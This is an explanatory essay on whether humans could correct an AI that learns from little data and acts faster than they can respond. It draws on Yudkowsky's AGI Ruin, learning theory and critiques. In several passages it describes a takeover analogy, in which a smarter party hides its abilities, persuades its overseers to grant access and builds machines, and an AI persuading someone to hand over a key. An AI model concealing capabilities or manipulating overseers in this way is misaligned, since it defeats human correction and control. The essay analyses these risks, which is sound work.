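# Learning from little data and acting faster than people can respond: what advanced AI would mean for human correction

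## The claim and its parts

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether humans could correct an AI system much more capable than themselves. One argument for doubt is that such a system would learn from very little evidence and act before anyone had time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made both points in one paragraph in 2022. That paragraph is the first item in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

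Yudkowsky makes three claims in the paragraph. He begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. After a day or so, he writes, it had surpassed everything people had learned about Go, without studying any human games. He uses the example to counter the expectation that a machine would reach the human level and then stall for lack of better players to copy. His second claim is that things much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need. He grants that there is a limit, since each bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) can eliminate at most half of the probability that a learner has spread over its hypotheses, but he thinks the limit is very high.

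Yudkowsky's last claim is that, "by default, barring intervention", not everything happens on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. The qualifier narrows the claim a good deal, because it leaves open that people could slow a system down or make it wait for approval. He also writes "easy", so people might still be able to react even when it is hard.

Readers have not always separated the claim about learning from the claim about speed. The same year, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave their views on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They labelled this item "data efficiency" and left the sentence about timescale out of their summary. The item was among those with the most agreement. One member agreed strongly and thought the point might be a major source of disagreement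 with the wider machine-learning field. Another agreed but did not accept that AI would pass the human level in a sudden jump. Some of the eight rated Yudkowsky's own text and others only the summary, so their agreement is good evidence of what they thought about learning but not about speed.

### The 2008 story

Both ideas go back to Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes reach Earth in an exact sequence, so they form a binary code. They stop after about a month and a half, having transmitted 4,194,304 bits.

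The bits form an image. Researchers notice that the sequence falls into groups of 32 and nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, which gives a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high. Neighbouring cells resemble each other more along one axis than the other, unlike those in an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, two theories remain. Either the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, gifted students get only the first 32 rows and have to predict the other 224.

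A second image arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits discredit the leading automaton theories, because those bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space, and physicists start working on the laws of motion. The third image forces a major revision of those laws. The fourth adds little, and by the fifth the images look almost exactly as the physicists expect. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He adds that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

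Over the following millennia in the story, the images show tentacled creatures trying to teach their audience the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation, that the simulators are not very intelligent, and that it should pretend to be unintelligent too. A million years pass before the simulators explain how to signal back. By then most people lie frozen, and successive crews of nine geniuses carry out their ancestors' plans. They study the simulators' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and read a handful of their physics papers. They spend about a century on the simulators' equivalent of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. Then they send orders to laboratories and persuade a stranger to mix some vials, and the contents assemble themselves into the first of three generations of microscopic machines.

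Counted from the simulators' first attempts to speak, all this takes three days for them and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about sixty billion to one. At that rate the ten years between two images last about five thousandths of a second for the simulators, and a simulator who took one second to become suspicious would have given humanity some 1,900 years. Yudkowsky mentions the two advantages separately in the closing line, where he writes that the simulators never realised what it meant that humanity was smarter than they were, "and thought faster". If people take the simulators' place and an AI takes humanity's, the story already contains both of the ideas that he compressed into one paragraph in 2022. It also includes concealment, which that paragraph lacks. The simulators fail to react partly because events move too quickly for them and partly because humanity hides what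 it knows.

### Terms

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data or experience. A student who can read a new alphabet after five examples of each letter is more sample-efficient than one who needs fifty. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, offers it as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He describes it as how much a learner has to see in a field before it can work there fluently and competently. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term more broadly to include generalisation, or how well learning carries over to new situations, because a system weak in either will do badly wherever data is scarce. Yudkowsky's claim is about amounts of evidence, so the narrower sense fits it better.

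Today's AI systems do most of their learning during training, when an algorithm adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit data. The parameters normally stay fixed after that, but a trained model can still learn from the material it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. Forethought rates in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, so measuring the sample efficiency of one doesn't tell us the sample efficiency of the other.

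Speed needs a similar distinction, between serial speed and throughput. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that each depend on the one before. Throughput is the total work it completes per second, including work done in parallel. A thousand translators can produce a thousand pages in the time one translator needs for one, but a client with a single page waits just as long. Companies can increase throughput by adding machines, but this does much less for serial speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends throughput as the better basis for comparing machines with people, and rejects comparing a chip's clock rate with the firing rate of neurons. Both quantities matter to a supervisor, because high serial speed shortens the time until a plan is complete and high throughput increases the amount of work that somebody has to check.

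Human correction means people noticing that an AI system is doing something wrong and stopping it, reversing what it did or retraining it. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart describe this kind of control in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, here a danger to humanity as a whole. People notice problems as they appear and respond while they are small. They adjust course, prepare for trouble they can foresee, and try to understand a situation before deciding what to do. People need time for all of this, because without it their choices would be no better than random.

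Grace and her colleagues compare the problem to stopping a car, which travels some distance before the driver touches the brake, so perfect brakes are not always enough. The driver's delay is a reaction time, the interval between a signal and the first response. The response time for correcting an AI system is longer, because it runs from the start of the problem to an effective correction and includes noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

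### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not write his paragraph as a formal argument, and he stops short of a conclusion about supervision. With one premise from elsewhere in his list, the argument has this form:

1. There is much room above human sample efficiency, and advanced AI systems will use it.
2. Advanced AI systems will act faster than people can respond.
3. Human correction works only if it arrives before the harm is irreversible.
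4. So people cannot rely on human correction.

The premise about irreversible harm comes from the third item of MIRI's list. Yudkowsky writes there that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but not from an error that kills them. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try that is dangerous enough to matter.

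The premise about speed compares R, the time people take to respond, with H, the time from the start of a problem until nobody can undo the harm. Correction arrives in time only if R < H, so whether a system is too fast depends on how quickly people can respond. If a system needs a week to do permanent damage, an organisation that takes a month to agree on a shutdown will act too late, but a technician who is watching the right screen and has a switch to hand can act in time.

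AI Impacts separates four things that could speed up: the actions of AI systems compared with the human work they replace, the arrival of new AI systems, the arrival of other technologies such as weapons, and the social changes that follow. Yudkowsky's sentence about timescale could cover all four, but the premise above concerns only the first. Grace and her colleagues also go beyond step 4 and conclude that a future which people have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. A milder worry about control has wider support. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind that year's International AI Safety Report consider autonomous systems particularly risky because they make it hard for people to step in and limit damage.

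If R is greater than H, correction comes too late however the system acquired its abilities, so the conclusion follows from speed and irreversibility without the premise about learning. Quick learning would reduce the warning supervisors get. They might otherwise see a system fail many times at something dangerous before it succeeds, but a system that needs few attempts gives them few failures to watch. Quick learning could also defeat an attempt to keep the system ignorant. In the story, the simulators give humanity only a few images and later a few papers, and humanity needs no more.

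Yudkowsky's qualifier "barring intervention" also applies to the conclusion. If an operator imposes a delay before every action with serious consequences, H grows, and the comparison may reverse.

### Why learning and speed are separate questions

A system could be very fast and still need a lot of data to learn. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, using a method that lets a program run through potentially billions of simulated attempts. Yudkowsky's example of AlphaZero therefore supports his claim that human ability is not an upper limit, but not his claim about learning from less evidence.

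Forethought expects the same mixture in far more general systems. By the time an AI company could make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, the systems would be more knowledgeable than the researchers, and much faster and more numerous, but they would probably still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill. Patel argues that companies would build such systems anyway because they can spread the cost of what a model learns over billions of sessions. Systems like these could outpace their supervisors without ever learning from little data.

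For the opposite case, suppose that time in Yudkowsky's story passed at the same rate for humanity and the simulators. People would still have worked out the outlines of the simulators' physics after three images, but the simulators would have had twenty years to check on their progress. An AI system that needed a person's approval before each action would be in a similar position, however little evidence it needed to learn.

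Speed and sample efficiency can still help to produce each other. Humanity in the story has ten years to think about each image, which partly explains how it succeeds with so little data. Forethought describes a nearer equivalent, in which a system could use computing time to generate its own practice material from a small amount of real data. Better sample efficiency can also save time, because collecting examples is slow. With today's methods, collecting enough examples of every job could take years or decades. Forethought estimates that a system that needed no more examples than a person does could have enough in a few months.

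## How little evidence a learner could need in theory

Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much a perfect reasoner could learn from a given amount of data. Their results can be used to test Yudkowsky's claim that the limits are very high. Most of the results rely on Bayesian updating, a rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence.

### Bits of evidence

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data. After each observation, it shifts its belief towards the hypotheses that made the observation more probable. To get the new odds on a hypothesis, the learner multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

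The essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* applies Bayes' rule to a lottery in which players have to match six numbers out of seventy. There are 131,115,985 possible tickets, so the odds of any one winning are 1 to 131,115,984. Suppose that a box always beeps at the winning combination but also beeps at a quarter of the losing ones. A beep is then four times as likely for the winner as for a loser, so it multiplies a ticket's odds by four. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so each beep is worth two bits. If fourteen independent boxes all beep at a ticket, they supply 28 bits and raise its odds to about 2 to 1. It takes 34 bits to bring the chance of error below 1%. Ten beeps are too few to identify the winner, because although a losing ticket gets that many only about once in a million times, there are so many tickets that around 125 losing ones would pass the same test.

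Ordinary observations can carry a lot of evidence. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu puts the prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu at one to a million, and the odds after he introduces himself at 20 to 1 or better. A few seconds of speech therefore shift the odds by a factor of at least 20 million, or roughly 24 bits. The introduction is such strong evidence because the listener already knows the language and knows that people seldom lie about their names.

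Thirty yes-or-no answers can pick out one hypothesis from 2^30, or a little over a billion, if the hypotheses start out equally likely, every answer is reliable, and every question splits the remaining hypotheses in half. Twenty-nine answers would not be enough, because they can turn out in only 2^29 different ways. Sixty answers would be enough for more than a billion billion hypotheses. Each additional answer doubles the number of hypotheses that can be told apart, so a modest amount of data can in principle identify one hypothesis among very many.

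A digit of raw data can carry less than one bit of evidence. *That Alien Message* points out that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a digit reveals nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner considers possible.

### The halving bound

In the paragraph on MIRI's list, Yudkowsky's example of a limit is that one bit can eliminate at most half of a learner's probability. A short calculation shows when this is true.

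Let every hypothesis make a definite prediction of the next binary digit. Hypotheses with a combined probability of p predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. If a 1 appears, the learner discards the hypotheses that predicted a 0, which hold 1 − p of the probability. If a 0 appears, it discards p. The learner itself expects a 1 with probability p, so the amount it expects to discard is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

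The average share discarded is largest when p is one half, where it equals one half. It is much smaller when the learner is already fairly sure what is coming. With p = 0.99, it is just under 2%.

A single digit can still eliminate far more than half of the probability. If p = 0.99 and a 0 appears, 99% of it is eliminated, so the bound holds only on average. Yudkowsky put this correctly in 2008, when he wrote that a bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half". In 2022 he left out the expectation, and taken literally, that version is false. The error does little harm to his argument, because large surprises are rare enough to keep the average at or below one half. If anything, the corrected version leaves more room for a learner to learn a great deal from one observation.

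The average depends on the learner's own probabilities. A learner with a badly mistaken prior may be surprised repeatedly and discard most of its hypotheses each time, because it had put so much probability on false ones. Even then, the surprises can't continue indefinitely, because a true hypothesis that starts with a probability of 1 in 2^30 can double its probability only 30 times before reaching certainty.

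Many hypotheses give probabilities for the next digit instead of definite predictions. Seeing the digit then shifts the learner's belief among these hypotheses without completely ruling out any of them, but one binary digit still supplies at most one bit of information on average.

### Solomonoff induction

All of this takes the hypotheses and the prior as given. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed a general way of choosing them in 1964. He included every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gave the simpler ones more weight. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, describes how the method predicts a sequence of binary digits:

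1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s.
2. Find every program whose output begins with the digits seen so far. Leave out any program that would still produce them without its own last digit, so as not to count the same program twice.
3. Give a program of length L the weight 2^−L. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each of its digits.
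4. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and separately the weights of those that print a 0.
5. Predict a 1 with a probability equal to its share of the combined weight.
6. When the next digit arrives, drop the programs that got it wrong and repeat.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 over and over forever, while a 35-bit program prints the same eight digits and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 32,768 times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

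*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the result as a compromise between two old principles. One, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is to keep every theory that fits the observations. The other, Occam's razor, from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is to keep only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps all the theories that fit but gives most of the weight to the simple ones. It also covers processes that involve chance, because the sum over programs is equivalent to a weighted average of all the probability laws that a computer could calculate.

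Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's errors have a limit. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K, or about 0.35K,

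plus a constant that does not depend on how long the sequence is. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the same bound as k ln √2 + O(1). Rathmanner and Hutter's figure is twice as large because they add up the errors on both possible digits.

If the shortest program for a process is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error of the predictions is at most about 347, ignoring the constant, whether the sequence has a million digits or a trillion. On average, the predictions can therefore be off by 0.5 or more at no more than about 1,400 digits.

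The halving argument shows why the number of errors is limited when the process involves no chance. Suppose the learner always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever it guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong digit, and the learner drops that weight. The total weight of all the programs starts at no more than 1, and it can't fall below the true program's weight, which stays at 2^−K. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the learner makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence goes on.

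### Short data and prior knowledge

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's bound as the key result that justifies his method for long sequences of low complexity. The restriction to long sequences matters for a claim about learning from little evidence. The bound limits the total squared error, and each digit can add at most 1 to that total, so for a process with a 1,000-bit program the bound rules out nothing during the first 347 digits.

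K also depends on the choice of computer in the first step. A program for one computer will run on another if a translator is added, and the translator's length is the same for every program. That extra length hardly matters over a million digits, but over a hundred it can matter more than anything in the data. Solomonoff treats this dependence as a way to include prior knowledge. A researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short codes, which makes K smaller and reduces the errors.

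Solomonoff also considers what happens when the subject changes. If a system answers algebra questions until its errors are very small and then starts to receive questions about linguistics, its errors grow again. A process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so K jumps and the bound allows for a new run of mistakes.

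Rathmanner and Hutter give an example in which K is large but most of the learning is over quickly. A sequence repeats one complicated image forever, and the image is about a million bits long even after compression. The bound on total errors is also about a million. After seeing the image once, however, the learner needs only a very short program to continue the sequence, because it can copy the image. They use a bound on future errors in which K measures only the information still missing, given the data so far.

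The amount of new evidence a learner needs depends on how much it already knows. This may help explain why in-context learning takes much less data than training from scratch.

Solomonoff's bound also includes complexity that may be irrelevant to the learner's task. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine training a program to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but the files contain all the complexity of the films, and the K in Solomonoff's bound includes both. They prove a separate bound for the labels alone. If a program of k bits can compute the rule within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels is at most on the order of k³(log k)⁴. This holds whatever the films contain, so a learner doesn't need to understand films to sort them. But the new bound is much looser. For a rule of 1,000 bits, k³ alone is a billion, compared with a few hundred in Solomonoff's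 bound for a whole process of that size. Both figures are upper limits, and a learner may do far better than either.

### Random examples and chosen questions

Learning theorists have another standard guarantee, which involves no prior at all. The learner has a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true. It receives random examples with correct labels and picks any hypothesis that fits all of them. The aim is an error rate of at most ε on new examples from the same source, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If |H| is the number of hypotheses, the learner has enough examples once their number m satisfies

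m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such hypothesis in H fits all m examples is below |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For 2^30 hypotheses, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives about 2,540 examples. With 2^60 hypotheses it gives about 4,620, so squaring the number of hypotheses less than doubles the number of examples needed. Halving the permitted error rate has a larger effect, doubling the number of examples.

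The ideal questioner needed only 30 answers to find exactly the right hypothesis among the same number. Part of the difference comes from the formula, which has to hold for every set of 2^30 hypotheses and so overstates the need in easier cases. Most of the rest comes from being able to choose the questions. Suppose the hypotheses are 2^30 positions for a boundary on a line, with everything to the left labelled "no" and everything to the right "yes". A learner that can ask about any point starts in the middle and halves the interval each time, so seven questions locate the boundary to within 1% of the line's length. A learner that receives random points has to wait for one to fall close to the boundary. If it always places its guess at the rightmost "no" it has seen, it needs 459 examples to be 99% sure of being within 1%.

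A learner that chooses its own yes-or-no questions can identify one of 2^30 possibilities with thirty answers only if it can ask questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly. A lock that opens for only one of 2^30 combinations doesn't allow such questions, because each failed attempt eliminates just one combination. Somebody trying them one at a time would need about half a billion attempts on average, and a more intelligent person would need just as many.

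The formula also breaks down when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, describe a bound that covers every possible program by taking its length into account. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of a rule on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than

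√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the rule in bits. To keep the difference within five percentage points at 99% confidence, a 100-bit rule needs about 15,000 examples and a 1,000-bit rule about 140,000. This is a long way from the few frames of video in Yudkowsky's example. But each example here contributes only a label, whereas a frame of video contains a great many digits.

### What no computer can calculate

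Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, which means that no program can carry it out exactly, however fast the computer. Some programs run for ever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have produced the right digits so far, and the sum will rise towards the true value, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that nobody can know how close it has come. Solomonoff adds that it is impossible to know whether a given program has the greatest weight. He writes that a real learner can at best find the set of programs with the largest total weight in the time available.

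Even a crude approximation takes a great deal of computation. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, but there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of that length or shorter. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need some 80,000 years to test them all.

Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *That Alien Message*, where he asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power and calls Solomonoff induction only a formalism. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to making efficient use of what its senses tell it. His claim requires only that a machine could learn usefully more from the same evidence than people do, even if it falls short of the ideal. Uncomputability doesn't rule that out, but it makes the gap between human learning and the ideal a poor guide to how much better a real machine could do.

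Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that any useful method a computer can run approximates Solomonoff's in some way. They concede that approximating it well in reasonably complex environments is still very difficult.

### No free lunch

Another objection is that no learner can be good at everything. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For problems with two possible labels, their average accuracy on cases they have not seen is 50%, the same as guessing.

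Suppose there are four kinds of mushroom and each may be edible or poisonous, so there are 16 possible assignments of labels. If all 16 are equally likely and a learner finds out the labels of three kinds, two assignments remain, one where the fourth kind is edible and one where it is poisonous. Any guess about the fourth kind then has a 50% chance of being right, however intelligent the learner is.

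The weak point is the assumption that all assignments are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes that this assumption already implies that the training data provide no evidence about the remaining labels. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption absurd for real situations. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is just as likely to be white.

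Goldblum and colleagues tested the assumption on real data by training neural networks to predict the labels in a range of datasets, including tables of figures and two well-known collections of images. They then counted the bits needed to store the network, the software to unpack it and the corrections for its mistakes. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. Random data almost never compress, because at most about one string of digits in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. The result therefore ruled out random labelling for those datasets with extremely high confidence.

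They also found that learning systems are already biased towards simplicity. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and larger versions of the model did so more strongly. Even untrained language models with random parameters showed some of the same bias. Networks designed to recognise images also did well on tables of non-visual data, such as airline delays.

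This is good evidence against the assumption behind the theorems, and it suggests that one general-purpose learner can succeed in many fields. It is much weaker evidence about how few examples such a learner could learn from, because the image networks trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Researchers also tend to collect data that they expect to contain a pattern.

Whether a preference for simplicity has a deeper justification is still disputed. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge the problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that people trust induction because it has worked in the past, which is itself an induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) discusses attempts to find a justification in results like the formula for finite sets of hypotheses. That formula holds as well for 2^30 complicated hypotheses as for 2^30 simple ones, as long as the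 learner chooses the set before seeing the data and the set includes the true one.

The theorems apply to people as well as machines, so if they ruled out efficient learning by a machine, they would rule it out for people too. They imply that a learner can learn from little data only if its prior suits the world it is in. People get much of their prior from evolution and experience, while a machine has to get its prior from its designers or from earlier data.

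### Information out of practical reach

Some conclusions follow from very little data but would take far too long to work out. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of binary digits that look like coin flips. Suppose the learner knows the program but not the 128-bit seed. There are 2^128 possible seeds and 2^256 possible strings of 256 digits, so the first 256 digits of output almost certainly fit only one seed. In the Bayesian sense, those digits are enough to determine the rest, because every later digit follows from the seed.

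Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a well-designed generator's output to its seed. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Mathematicians have not proved that a shortcut is impossible, but cryptographers have studied the best designs for decades without finding a practical one.

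If the program and its seed together take 5,000 bits, Solomonoff's ideal learner would make at most 5,000 wrong guesses and then predict the stream perfectly. A learner with any realistic amount of computing power would keep getting half the digits wrong. A finite search would solve this problem, so it is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but the search is much too long for anyone to carry out. In cases like this, sample efficiency depends on computing power, and we can infer little about what a real system could learn from a limit that counts only bits of evidence.

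The usual reply is that the world is structured and not adversarial. Cryptographers take care to hide the seed, whereas nobody designed falling objects to hide the law of gravity. This reply requires structure that a learner can find in a reasonable time, which structure in Kolmogorov's sense does not guarantee. A million digits from a pseudorandom generator have a description only a few thousand bits long, but the hidden seed makes that description hard to find. Goldblum and colleagues compressed real data with ordinary neural networks on ordinary computers. Their results show that much of the structure in such data is within reach, but cannot show how much remains undiscovered.

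People also create problems of this kind on purpose. If an operator encrypts its files with a strong 128-bit key, a system that learns quickly everywhere else faces the same hopeless search for the key as anyone else. To read the files, it would have to get the key some other way, for example by persuading somebody to hand it over.

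## What observation cannot settle without experiment

With an encrypted file, the data determine the answer, and the difficulty is searching for it. A learner can also have data that fit several hypotheses equally well, and then no amount of computing power will show which one is true. Statisticians call hypotheses identifiable if they give different probabilities to the data a learner could receive. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds however many observations the learner makes.

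In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. This claim has caused a long argument about what observation can settle without experiment. He adds that the reasoner might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see a bent blade of grass. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, mass curves space and time, and falling objects follow the curves. In Newton's older theory, every mass attracts every other with a force that grows with both masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. Yudkowsky allows that the reasoner might not consider general relativity more likely than Newton's theory.

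### Two readings of the claim

The claim could mean that the machine would have general relativity among its candidate theories, or that it would have grounds to believe the theory. The first is true of Solomonoff's ideal learner even before it sees the apple, because it includes every computable theory from the start. A real machine can work on only a limited number of theories, so general relativity would have to rank high enough to be, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

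In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to a version closer to the claim about belief. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity among its top hypotheses after three frames of an apple, and would also give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Titotal grants that "invent" might mean only writing down the equations, but he says a monkey at a typewriter could do that, and what matters is whether the knowledge gained from the frames could be used to achieve anything.

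Yudkowsky's hedge makes his claim weaker than the one titotal attacks. But he uses the apple to show how much a reasoner can get from its senses, and it shows this only if the frames help the machine reach general relativity as a hypothesis. The frames would add nothing if the machine could reach it through mathematics alone, and Yudkowsky himself points out that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it.

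### What three frames contain

Titotal agrees that the first few frames are very informative. He assumes that the machine has worked out how the file encodes a picture, which is not guaranteed. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre move further than those near its edge, and some patterns disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. The machine could infer from these changes that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object.

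A third frame makes it possible to measure acceleration. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the apple's positions in three frames and Δt is the time between frames, then

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt².

At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the expression in brackets about 11 millimetres. If each pixel covers half a millimetre, that is 22 pixels, which is easy to see. The machine would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration was constant, because a curve of constant acceleration passes through any three positions. It also could not determine the acceleration in metres per second squared, because an apple twice as large, twice as far away and falling twice as far in the same time would produce the same pictures.

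After that, titotal argues, the returns diminish fast. Once twenty frames have established a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing, because the machine could already predict it. Errors can be correlated too. Suppose that each frame gives an estimate of the acceleration, and that the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of ρ because the same lens distorts every frame. Averaging n such estimates is only as accurate as averaging

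n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred frames are worth about nine independent estimates, and a million are worth just under ten.

One commenter on titotal's essay guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while a picture supplies a couple of megabytes, which by that count is plenty of data. Titotal replies that most of that data has no bearing on the question. He says you would learn little more from a 400-megapixel camera than from a Game Boy camera if you used it in a dark room with the lens cap on.

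### Theories that fit the same fall

The frames show that the apple accelerates downwards, but not why. Titotal lists several explanations other than Newton's. The camera could be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. An unseen property like electric charge could pull objects down, or objects could naturally accelerate unless something stops them. A better camera would not rule out the spaceship, because according to general relativity, nobody in a small closed room can tell steady acceleration from gravity.

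Newton's explanation also needs a planet outside the picture, with about 10²⁵ times the mass of the apple and its centre thousands of kilometres away. Titotal thinks that Occam's razor counts heavily against this. Commenters disagreed, arguing that any sensible reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the frame. Titotal also argues that two apples falling side by side, without moving towards each other, are evidence against Newtonian gravity, but they are evidence only against Newtonian gravity without a planet. With a planet, Newton's theory predicts those frames as well as a simple rule that everything falls at the same rate, so the frames don't change the odds between the two.

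The frames can't show how gravity changes with distance either. Commenters argued that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading evenly covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Titotal accepted it as a guess but asked what evidence there was that the force changed with distance at all. As an apple falls one metre, the Earth's pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million. This moves the apple about 50 nanometres further, which is about a ten-thousandth of a half-millimetre pixel.

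Near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by less than one part in a billion. The machine couldn't detect even that difference, because it doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance and could adjust it to fit either theory. Its choice between them therefore depends on its prior. One commenter suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind that took curved space for granted. Titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is easier to compute, but conceded that general relativity could count as simpler for somebody who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. A machine with three pictures of an apple doesn't know those things. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

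### Measuring the pull between two apples

To see that masses attract each other, the machine would have to detect the pull between two objects in the picture. Titotal works out the size of this pull for two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. With G as the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, Newton's law gives

F = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Titotal's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹² is more than ten times too small, so his results for distance and time are also wrong. Each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, compared with the 0.1 nanometres he gives. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet in a little over a day, compared with his five days.

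His point still holds after the correction, because 1.3 nanometres is nearly 400,000 times smaller than a half-millimetre pixel. He estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction. If the errors were random and about one pixel per clip, the machine would have to average about 140 billion clips to bring the error down to the size of the effect. But the errors may not be random. As titotal notes, putting two apples side by side could change the airflow so that it pushes them together slightly, an error that averaging more clips would not remove.

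Even without air, the apples' paths would converge, because both fall towards the centre of the Earth. Apples that start half a metre apart would come about 80 nanometres closer over a fall of one metre, more than ten thousand times as much as their attraction to each other would move them. A machine that could detect this movement could easily mistake it for a pull between the apples.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798. He used heavy balls of about 160 kg, a rod hung from a wire thin enough to twist under very small forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. When he moved the heavy balls to the other side of the rod, their attraction reversed direction while steady influences stayed the same, so he could separate the two. Programmers use the same method to work out an undocumented file format. They change one setting in the program that writes the file,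 save it again and look for the bytes that differ. An observer who can only collect more files has to rely on finding some that happen to differ in just one setting.

### What else is in the picture

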